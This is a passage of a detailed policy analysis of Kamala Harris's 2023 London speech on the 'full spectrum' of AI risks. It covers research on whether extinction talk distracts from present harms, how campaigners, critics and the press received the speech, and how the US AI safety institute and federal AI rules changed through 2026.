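The accumulative hypothesis only partly supports Harris's use of "existential". It fits disinformation best, because a society that can't agree on facts will handle every other crisis badly. Biased policing could plausibly contribute by destroying trust in the state. It is much harder to see how one man's threats against his partner bring civilisation closer to collapse, and Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social risks have existential implications. Harris said her examples mattered because of what they did to the people involved, and didn't argue that they might accumulate. Many in the present-harms camp would say that a wrongful imprisonment matters whether or not it endangers civilisation.

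The hypothesis is more useful as advice about what to watch. Kasirzadeh suggests central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. This gives "full spectrum" some practical meaning, but she does not say how anyone would recognise that the damage was approaching a dangerous level.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

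In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and away from wrongful arrests, discrimination and deepfake pornography.

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had volunteered to help write the extinction statement, replied to this worry in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that the two problems share causes: developers can't make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition pushes organisations to use them too early with too little accountability. One of their examples is a health system's algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent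 less. Independent audits might catch both that sort of mistake and a more dangerous one, in which case attention to one problem could help with the other, but this argument doesn't show where people's attention actually goes.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that directly. Their 2025 PNAS paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

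Participants in each experiment saw one of three sets of five news headlines with short opening texts, or no headlines. The sets were about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, and its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

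The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale of whether AI could cause existential harm, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen at the same time, but they mostly didn't.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
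|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Would matter (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Would matter (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

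A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjustment accounts for the number of things Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only one result is clearly distinguishable from chance. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm, which is the opposite of a distraction effect.

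The only fall was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment's results are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but not with one of 0.42.

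Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they read. They thought the two kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened.

The experiments have two limits that bear on the dispute. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the worry is about years of coverage. They also rated each danger separately, so they could rate both as high as they liked. In real life attention is limited, and someone who cares equally about two problems may have time to write to a legislator about only one.

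Later research suggests that the threat of extinction doesn't hold enough public attention to crowd out much else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Messages about risks to jobs and children worked best, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit.

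Trippenbach and most of the co-authors work for organisations that want stronger public pressure on AI, and they take existential risk seriously, so they probably didn't welcome the result. Their study is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's but doesn't replicate it, because it measured what mobilises people, not whether one message weakens another.

### Would ministers react in the same way?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hanna and Bender were complaining mainly about regulators, and nobody has tested them. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is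 not true".

There is little reason to think that ministers respond very differently from other people. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that he found a significant difference between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Experiments on elites are often small and could miss real differences, but the figure suggests that a minister who read those five headlines would probably respond much as other people did.

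A survey participant can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but ministers have to divide limited time and space between the two. The Bletchley summit had two days, eight roundtables on the first day, and about 100 seats, so a session on loss of control left less room for other topics. Civil servants' time and space in a bill are limited in the same way. One problem could therefore distract a government from the other even if every official cared about both.

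Ministers also hear about AI from different people, through months of briefings and meetings, many of them with companies that have a stake in which risks the government regulates. Public opinion may not correct them. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues voters don't rank highly, and voters still rank AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

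Kayser-Bril (2026) claims in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that this kind of distraction did happen. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril notes that a 2021 European Commission document didn't mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and then praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

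The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction caused the retreat. Lobbying about costs and competition with the United States could have produced the same result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar weakness in the general claim that extinction talk drives hype and investment. ChatGPT could have both attracted money to AI and made people worry about where it was heading. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms, though they could do so without mentioning extinction.

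The timing of British policy is a small piece of evidence against the claim. The government published its AI white paper, which Lilian Edwards said made no regulatory changes, in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. Ministers had therefore already decided against new laws on present harms when Sunak began to quote the statement. Extinction talk may have made that decision easier to defend later, but it can't have been the original reason.

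A proper test would measure the staff, money and parliamentary time a government gives to discrimination, fraud and deepfakes before and after it takes up extinction risk, and compare them with the same measures for a similar government that did not take it up. This would be difficult because few governments are similar enough to compare.

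## How the two camps and the press received it

Groups that campaign on present harms mostly welcomed Harris's speech, though some of their allies wanted binding rules, which she was in no position to offer. Reactions from the extinction-risk camp that week are harder to find, and its sharpest arguments date from 2024, when she ran for president. All of these reactions come from people who chose to comment in public, so they show how someone could read the passage but are poor evidence of what either camp thought as a whole.

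### Praise from the present-harms camp

Two Democrats in Congress, Representative Sara Jacobs of California and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, responded the same day. In a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023), they applauded Harris for "adopting an inclusive definition of AI safety". They also supported her call for legislation, which they said was urgently needed.

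The lawmakers Markey and Jacobs (2023) had asked for something similar in a letter to Harris dated 31 October, the day before the speech. They stressed that efforts to govern AI should "promote fundamental rights and democratic values". Harris agreed with them, but their letter is very unlikely to have shaped her speech, because a White House official was already describing the speech's message to reporters that day.

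On 2 November Amba Kak repeated Harris's argument at Bletchley Park. Kak was executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that had signed the open letter to Sunak. The Prime Minister had just announced a voluntary agreement with companies on testing models before release. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) responded by asking what safety means and "safety for whom?" She then cited Harris as saying that the risks of losing health coverage, or of false imprisonment because of facial recognition, "are existential".

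Harris had only asked questions, and Kak turned them into a statement that left out "for him" and "for his family". This stronger version is easier to attack, because critics can reply that one man's insurance problem doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

The most organised praise came on 10 November, in a letter to Harris from a coalition led by the Tech Oversight Project (2023). The headline refers to the Project "and 19" other organisations, but the letter lists only 19 in total, including the Project. The coalition includes the two big American teachers' unions, the digital-rights groups Access Now and Fight for the Future, and the consumer group Public Citizen. The groups commended Harris for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms" and offered to work with her on future efforts.

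The coalition repeated her examples of the senior, the woman and the young father, but left out the word "existential", along with cyberattacks, bioweapons and threats to humanity. In its announcement, the Project went further and thanked Harris for tackling today's harms "over industry-led talking points" that obscure them. This credited her with taking a side, which she had been careful not to do. She had asked for action on both kinds of threat and never described concern about extinction as an industry talking point.

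The coalition claimed more about elections than the evidence supported. It wrote that deepfake videos had been "used to sway the electorate" in Slovakia, though the best-known fake there was an audio recording with no proven effect. Its other example was a fake recording of the British opposition leader Keir Starmer, which the coalition itself said had already been discredited.

Advocacy groups have a practical reason to thank a vice president who uses their examples, because they want her to keep doing it. But Politico, in a story the Tech Oversight Project later reprinted, found a similar response from an audience member with no obvious stake in the dispute. Toccara Baker, an American marketing executive living in Britain, said Harris "brought it down to a level for people to really think about".

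### Critics who wanted binding rules

Twelve of the civil society and university participants at Bletchley Park issued a joint statement on 1 November, the day of the speech. They included Alondra Nelson, Deb Raji, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which Alexandra Reeve Givens runs. The statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), responds to the summit and does not mention Harris, so it bears on her speech only indirectly.

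Much of what the signatories wanted matches what Harris said. They wanted governments to address the "full range of risks", starting by enforcing laws that already applied to AI. Harris had also said that existing laws covered AI companies. But the signatories wanted regulation with legal force and rejected "self-regulatory or voluntary measures". They asked for independent testing at every stage of development, ways for injured people to get redress, legal liability, and new powers for regulators to punish companies.

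Harris agreed with part of this criticism. She called the companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step" and asked Congress for legislation. But many of her announcements, including a $200 million pledge from foundations and a declaration on military AI that 30 countries had joined, also depended on voluntary cooperation. She could promise rules for the government's own use of AI and point to the reporting duties in Biden's order, but only Congress could pass a law on liability, and it showed little sign of doing so.

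The signatories also warned against treating AI safety as "a purely scientific endeavor to be studied in lab settings". Their warning is relevant to the AI safety institute Harris announced that day, which was to write standards for testing models. Researchers in a lab can measure how often facial recognition software picks the wrong face, but they can't easily measure whether a detective will then arrest the man it picked without checking where he was.

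The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a surprising signatory, because it is a British think tank that works on extreme risks and its head of AI policy was publicly pleased with the summit's progress. It could sign because the statement presents action on today's harms as "critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years may doubt there is time to deal with today's harms first, but independent testing and legal liability would be useful to them too.

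In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, Givens said she worried that the summit's "narrow focus on long-term safety harms" might distract policymakers and companies from the ways AI was already affecting people's rights. She had given Harris much the same warning in July.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had a more basic objection in the same article. She was starting to worry that "even trying to focus on risks" helped corporations at the expense of people. It "set off red flags" for her that so many companies had been willing to sign up to a risk-based approach that week. She wanted governments to start with people's rights and how to protect them before considering what the technology might do badly.

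Mitchell did not mention Harris, but her objection also applies to the phrase "full spectrum", which covers more risks but still frames the issue in terms of risk. However, Harris's four examples begin with people, and her speech also covered privacy, equal access and human rights. Mitchell's evidence also has another possible explanation. Companies may have signed because the promises required little of them, in which case a promise about rights that required equally little would have attracted them just as easily.

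Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who had signed the joint statement, told the magazine that discussion at the summit left out harms to data labellers, the workers who prepare AI training data. Harris's speech also left out these harms.

Other critics thought Biden's executive order, which Harris was promoting in London, was too weak. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, welcomed the order in testimony to a Senate committee on 8 November, but called its enforcement mechanisms and its incentives for companies "weak and underspecified" (*Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, 2023). She put the responsibility on politicians, telling the senators that if a dog chases a child on a bicycle, she blames the owner who didn't put it on a leash.

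Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told GZERO Media that the order "stops short of prohibiting" really harmful uses of AI in areas such as federal law enforcement. The gap is awkward because Harris used a wrongly imprisoned father as an example in her speech. But even a ban on federal use would not have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests, because local police made them.

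### The extinction-risk camp in November 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter and takes extinction risk very seriously, did not comment on Harris's speech in *On the UK Summit*, his long review of the summit. He discussed Sunak's closing speech, the companies' safety policies, King Charles's message and Elon Musk's interview with the Prime Minister. He also wrote that many people thought Biden's order had somewhat overshadowed the summit, and he called the timing "unfortunate".

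Mowshowitz was one writer and had a lot to cover, so his silence doesn't mean the camp ignored her. But his complaints show that he was watching for mentions of existential risk. He considered the summit a success, but regretted that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed there, spoke of "catastrophic" harm and neglected existential risk. He found it "deeply disappointing" that Sunak, who had previously named existential risk as a priority, avoided doing so in his closing speech. Control AI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, made the same two complaints.

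On the first day of the summit, Harris told an audience in London that AI-enabled attacks "could endanger the very existence of humanity". People now remember her speech for diluting the word "existential", but it stated the danger to humanity more directly than the summit's declaration did, even though many critics thought the summit was obsessed with that danger.

Mowshowitz also had little patience for the argument over which harms should get attention. Responding to another writer's reflections on the summit, he emphatically agreed that the supposed trade-off was "itself a distraction from doing good things". Someone with that view could easily accept a "full spectrum" definition of AI safety but might still object to how Harris argued for it.

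### Views from outside the camps

Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put Harris closer to the summit's critics. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, he wrote that the greatest point of contention was whether a focus on frontier models undermined work on bias, discrimination and automation. He thought Harris had "channeled this criticism" and "arguably presented a more diplomatic version" of what a large community of sceptics was saying.

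Frank's reading fits what Harris's aides told reporters, and "more diplomatic" is accurate. Many of the sceptics he described thought that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety and that the summit was the result. Harris criticised companies that put profit first but never accused the summit of serving them. Frank also reported that most of the civil-society organisations in town gathered at the British Library because they weren't invited to Bletchley Park. He warned that policymakers were underestimating how sceptical such groups had become.

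Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit and thought it a very good idea. But in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he wrote that Sunak had struggled to combine a "probably remote" existential threat with AI's benefits and practical risks, and that Harris managed this "a little more deftly". In his view, she was "not entirely dismissive" of existential risk but left no doubt that Washington cared most about practical measures.

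Martin based his preference partly on experience, recalling that governments once worried, in good faith, about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and so paid too little attention to the software flaws behind everyday data theft and disruption. One mistaken forecast about an older technology is weak evidence about AI, but it is an example of governments preparing for the wrong threat, given by someone who knows the field well.

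Martin's own position also creates a problem for Harris's definition. He described people like himself as "securo-pragmatists", who think AI brings a series of largely separate and manageable problems. Disruption to jobs, false information and military AI need completely different responses, so on this view there is "no single such thing as AI safety". Harris instead put everything from bioweapons to benefits software under one heading. That may help a politician broaden a conversation, but an agency would still need to know which problem to work on.

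The harshest review appeared in The Spectator, a British conservative magazine, on 2 November. In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, Colwell called the speech "impressively rubbish". Colwell granted that Harris had acknowledged AI could kill everyone, though "not explicitly". But Colwell argued that Harris had used the language of civil rights because she was comfortable with it, when sometimes the issue really is that the technology "might kill all of us".

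Colwell's other argument was that people already do all the things on Harris's list. Insurers drop old people by accident, courts jail the innocent, and disinformation is "a permanent evil" that AI did not invent. This is true, and the White House had more or less conceded it in the background note that Bilbassy-Charters passed to reporters, which describes these as harms that AI "has exacerbated". But software can repeat a single mistake across thousands of cases and leave the victim unsure whom to blame. Colwell's stronger point was that AI might also reduce human error, which Harris barely discussed outside medicine and science.

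Colwell also complained that Harris had said nothing good about AI and democracy, but Harris had described a future of AI "where we make our democracies stronger", though she didn't explain how.

The piece ends by dividing everyone into two sides. On one, Musk and Dominic Cummings, once Boris Johnson's chief adviser, think AI could kill us all. On the other, Harris and Nick Clegg think such talk is a cover for the real problem of bias. Harris had said nothing of the kind, and she was an unlikely ally for Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Martin, writing about the same week, sorted people differently and counted Clegg among the optimists, who have a benign view of the technology's dangers.

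Other conservative and libertarian criticism was mostly about regulation rather than the word "existential". Brent Skorup of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, told GZERO Media that Biden's order contained "very troubling" assertions of government oversight, although he liked its protections for privacy and civil liberties. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order and support AI development rooted in free speech. Those objections would apply to some of Harris's proposals on disinformation, but neither Skorup nor the party was responding to her speech.

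### How the headlines framed it

News editors had to choose whether to focus on the summit, Harris's initiatives, her definition of safety or her rivalry with Sunak. The headlines in the table come from stories about the first day. The New York Times headline is from a White House round-up that The American Presidency Project archived. The Associated Press (AP) mentioned Harris in an early headline but not in a later one, which the American broadcaster PBS ran on its site as *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

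| Outlet | Headline, or the relevant part of it | What it put first |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris" | Present harms |
| AP, early version | "Kamala Harris says more must be done right now" | Urgency |
| AP, later version on PBS | "Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks" | The summit |
| Reuters | "Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI risks" | Her definition |
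| Politico | "Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off" | Rivalry with Sunak |

Reuters stayed closest to the speech. In its headline, The Times, like Kak, turned Harris's question "is that not existential for him?" into a statement that existential harm had arrived. Anyone who read only that headline would have little reason to think Harris had also warned about the end of humanity.

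Politico treated the day as a contest, opening its story with "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss". Reuters touched on the same theme, quoting the AI executive Sachin Dev Duggal, who said the clash with Harris's embassy event "undermines the core focus here".

AP reporters fairly summarized Harris as wanting action on the full spectrum of risks, "not just existential threats". They also wrote, in a version Newsday ran as *UK summit aims to tackle thorny issues around cutting-edge AI risks*, that she urged Britain and other countries "to go further and faster". In the speech, she did not tell Britain to do anything. Her call for laws to be passed "swiftly" was about the United States.

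The Independent ran two headlines within a day that described the speech differently. Hughes (2023), *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk of ‘existential’ AI threat*, appeared at 9:22 on the morning of the speech, and its headline could have led readers to take her for an ally of the extinction-risk camp. The later story, *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI risks*, begins with her saying that concern had to go beyond "existential" fears.

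Other outlets each focused on one half of the passage. Lee (2023) reported in *VP Kamala Harris to announce global AI safety initiatives in London speech*, a preview for the news agency UPI, that Harris considered "speculative" AI risks profound. The summit's critics often use the word "speculative", but Harris did not use it in the speech. The trade site ETCentric reported almost the opposite on 3 November. According to its article *Nations Sign the Bletchley Declaration in Support of Ethical AI* (2023), Harris warned that existential threats from AI are "very real" and summed up the prevailing view of the governments at the summit.

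Some editors chose the parts of the speech that suited their readers. The insurance trade press ran Becker's *Kamala Harris spotlights AI's potential harm in health insurance*. The Washington Times (2023), a conservative daily, began with her declaration that the Biden administration would lead in setting international rules, and named cyberattacks and manipulation as her concerns.

### Rereadings in 2024

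After Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, people who cared about AI policy went back to the speech for clues about how Harris would govern. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that she took the potential risks of AI seriously and quoted her on the existence of humanity, bioweapons and cyberattacks. It noted that she had found voluntary commitments insufficient, then added that she had "also" shown an interest in present harms. In the speech, Harris had likewise named the threats to humanity before present harms.

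The Tech Oversight Project reread the same speech that month and called Harris "a champion for AI safety". Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, said this meant protecting Americans from "real-world harms that are happening right now". Haworth used "AI safety" in the broad sense Harris had proposed, but left out the part about humanity as a whole.

Chakravorti's case for Harris, written in August, hardly depended on the passage. He argued that her main concern had been the risks of unregulated AI, such as bias and abuse, and advised her campaign to connect the subject to jobs, health care and education. He used "existential" for autonomous weapons and US-China tension, a third meaning of the word or at least a third set of examples.

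People worried about extinction risk were more divided in online discussions that year. One commenter thought Harris's questions showed, at best, that she didn't know what "existential" meant. Another liked the phrases "full spectrum" and "additional threats" because they didn't dismiss existential risk, but warned that everyone was reading a lot into little evidence. A third suggested that she might take the risk seriously and still talk about existing problems, because that makes it easier to win political support. None of these commenters spoke for the camp as a whole.

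The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who argued that Harris mentioned the danger to humanity only out of politeness to her host. The commenter argued that nobody who truly feared everyone's death would put it beside one person's insurance problem and then never mention it again. The commenter also cited Politico's description of the speech as a "rebuke" to Sunak, using the reporters' framing as evidence of what Harris believed.

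The politeness theory is possible but not very convincing. The British government's introduction to the summit did not mention extinction, so Harris could have been courteous while speaking only about serious misuse. But Sunak had quoted the extinction statement a few days earlier, and she may have felt she had to acknowledge it.

The criticism led one writer to revise a comparison of the presidential candidates that had described Harris as concerned about existential risk. The writer agreed that the quotations were weak evidence of her personal views, and changed the text to say that she tended to focus on present harms but had expressed "some concern" about existential risk.

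These readers disagreed mostly because they used different evidence. Transformer relied on Harris's statement that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while her critics relied on what she emphasised, her examples of a man, a woman and a father harmed by AI. Listeners who take emphasis as a sign of priorities will hear "but let us be clear" as a change of subject, while those who take the sentence literally will notice that she called these other threats "additional". Some people arguing online thought the Biden administration's record was better evidence than either, because if Harris became president, her staff and party would shape AI policy whatever she privately believed.

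## What governments did with the "full spectrum" definition

On the day Harris spoke, governments at Bletchley Park acknowledged both kinds of risk but made detailed plans for only one. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and posed significant risks there. They listed fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human oversight among the issues that needed attention, raised concerns about deceptive content, and called all these issues "critically important".

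Then they turned to "particular safety risks" at the frontier, meaning misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their joint agenda for research, testing and policy covers these frontier risks. On bias and privacy, they mostly welcomed work under way elsewhere. Disinformation is the only societal harm that also appears in the frontier passage. A government could sign this and still consider discrimination important but not really a safety problem, which is the view Harris was arguing against.

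The roundtable on frontier AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, came much closer to Harris's language. Its summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describes societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". On the same page, the summary of the session on loss of control uses "existential" in its technical sense. According to that summary, current models "do not present an existential risk", but the evidence was insufficient to rule one out from future models. The government noted that the page was not a statement of British policy.

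The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published the next day, did not use "existential" in the broader sense. British officials wrote that societal risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat", and that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Those were the subjects of three of the four roundtables on risk, all except Schaake's.

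Further down, the officials recorded that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. This is hard to reconcile with the list of pressing risks, and they conceded that participants disagreed about priorities. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers repeated the list but left out the passage about equal urgency.

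Harris's speech probably did not prompt the declaration's passages on present harms, because governments agreed the text on the day she spoke, and officials from 28 countries could hardly have rewritten it that afternoon. Schaake's session had been on the programme since 16 October and was in the first of the day's two sets of roundtables, so it may have ended before Harris began. Harris's office had already put its argument in the press the day before, so Schaake could have picked up "existential" there, or just used a common phrase.

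American negotiators may have asked for some of this wording in the weeks before, which would fit Harris's remark that the American role was to "require" attention to the full spectrum. But the Europeans, who were then negotiating their own AI law, may also have asked for it. Only drafts of the declaration, or an account from someone present at the negotiations, could show who asked for what.

### The American institute

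Harris had more influence over American policy. Four of her seven London initiatives were substantial: the AI safety institute, draft rules for the government's use of AI, the declaration on military AI, and $200 million from foundations. The others were a hackathon to block AI-generated robocalls, a call for international standards on labelling content, and a planned pledge with a coalition of 38 countries on responsible government use of AI.

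The Biden administration later gave the speech a good deal of credit. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (26 July 2024) said that agencies had "acted boldly" following Biden's order and the calls to action in Harris's speech. Biden had left the presidential race and endorsed her five days earlier, so the administration had a fresh reason to mention her. The order itself gave agencies tasks and deadlines, which would have bound them even without the speech.

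Of the announcements, the institute best matched her definition of AI safety. The White House said the institute would test models for dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on labelling AI content, protecting privacy and reducing "harmful algorithmic discrimination". In 2024 it formed testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A month later, Fortune (2025) noted that this had not abolished the institute, but judged the institute "effectively done for" because the administration reportedly planned to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, its parent agency.

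In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a different job. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He wanted evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

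In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the centre five areas of focus, and algorithmic discrimination was no longer among them. The five were spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

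But testing of powerful models expanded. In May 2026 the centre reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new administration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

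Trump's later measures on advanced models had a similar emphasis. In June he signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had called for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework in August for testing how well models can hack. The White House still hadn't released the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

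The centre's latest name comes from a September 2026 order in which Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the order uses the old term's legal definition for the new one. The centre therefore still covers the same technology.

The institute Harris announced still exists, under its third name and without its remit on discrimination. It is also weak. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director at the time. One had lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

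The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking why it no longer released reports on how safely models perform. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has still released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users, and NIST is taking comments on it until February 2027.

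### Rules for the government's own AI

The draft rules for federal agencies were the part of Harris's package most relevant to the people in her examples. They covered AI used in health, benefits, employment, policing and immigration. Agencies would have to assess a system's likely effects, consult the public and give people a way to appeal. The rules would apply only to federal agencies, not to private insurers or city police.

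The Biden administration kept this promise within five months. It issued the final rules on 28 March 2024 and a further directive that September, as listed in Ropes & Gray's *White House Issues Guidance on Use and Procurement of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Harris announced the March rules herself, giving the example of a veterans' hospital that would have to show a diagnostic tool did not produce racially biased results before using it. By July 2024, at least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

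Trump's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced both directives in April 2025 but kept several of their requirements. Agencies using "high-impact" AI must still test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, and offer human review and a chance to appeal. The law firm Covington lists these duties in *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (Covington, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) nevertheless credits Trump with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

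Biden's rules had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. Where rights were at stake, agencies had extra duties, including looking for discrimination and reducing it. Trump's officials merged the categories and dropped the extra duties. Someone wrongly refused a benefit can still appeal, but the rules no longer specifically require the agency to check beforehand whether its software refuses some groups more often than others.

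A critic told FedScoop in 2025 that the core requirements survived "on paper" but that it was not yet clear how faithfully agencies would apply them. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. According to FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, the Labor Department, NASA and the State Department were among those that met the deadline, while others reclassified some of their systems or still had work to do.

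FedScoop reported that the departments of Homeland Security and Justice were among the agencies not ready for the AI risk management deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). These departments run immigration enforcement and federal policing, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the newer rules are harder to apply consistently because they leave more to each agency.

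The word "bias" stayed in federal policy with a different meaning. In July 2025 Trump barred agencies from using models that include "ideological biases or social agendas". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts for language models. This policy is about a chatbot's political slant, whereas Harris was talking about facial recognition that misidentifies some people more often than others.

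### Military AI and the foundations' money

Harris was promoting a declaration on military AI that the United States had launched in February 2023. Countries that join accept norms such as obeying international humanitarian law, training personnel, and putting military AI through rigorous testing and legal review. She said 30 countries had joined, while the White House fact sheet lists 31, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan but not China or Russia. The State Department's list had more than 50 countries by late 2024.

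The declaration did not depend on Biden's executive order, so revoking the order did not end it. Its practical effect is hard to judge because it is a political commitment, not a treaty, and outsiders can rarely see how an army tests its weapons. A government that already followed the practices listed in the declaration could also join without changing anything.

Ten private foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society, pledged the $200 million, so a new president could not cancel it. They promised to form a network and coordinate their grants around five aims, including protecting democracy and rights, helping workers, and making AI more transparent. The White House said they "have collectively committed" the money, a phrase that could cover grants they had already planned. Measuring how much Harris's announcement added would require knowing what each foundation would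 have spent anyway.

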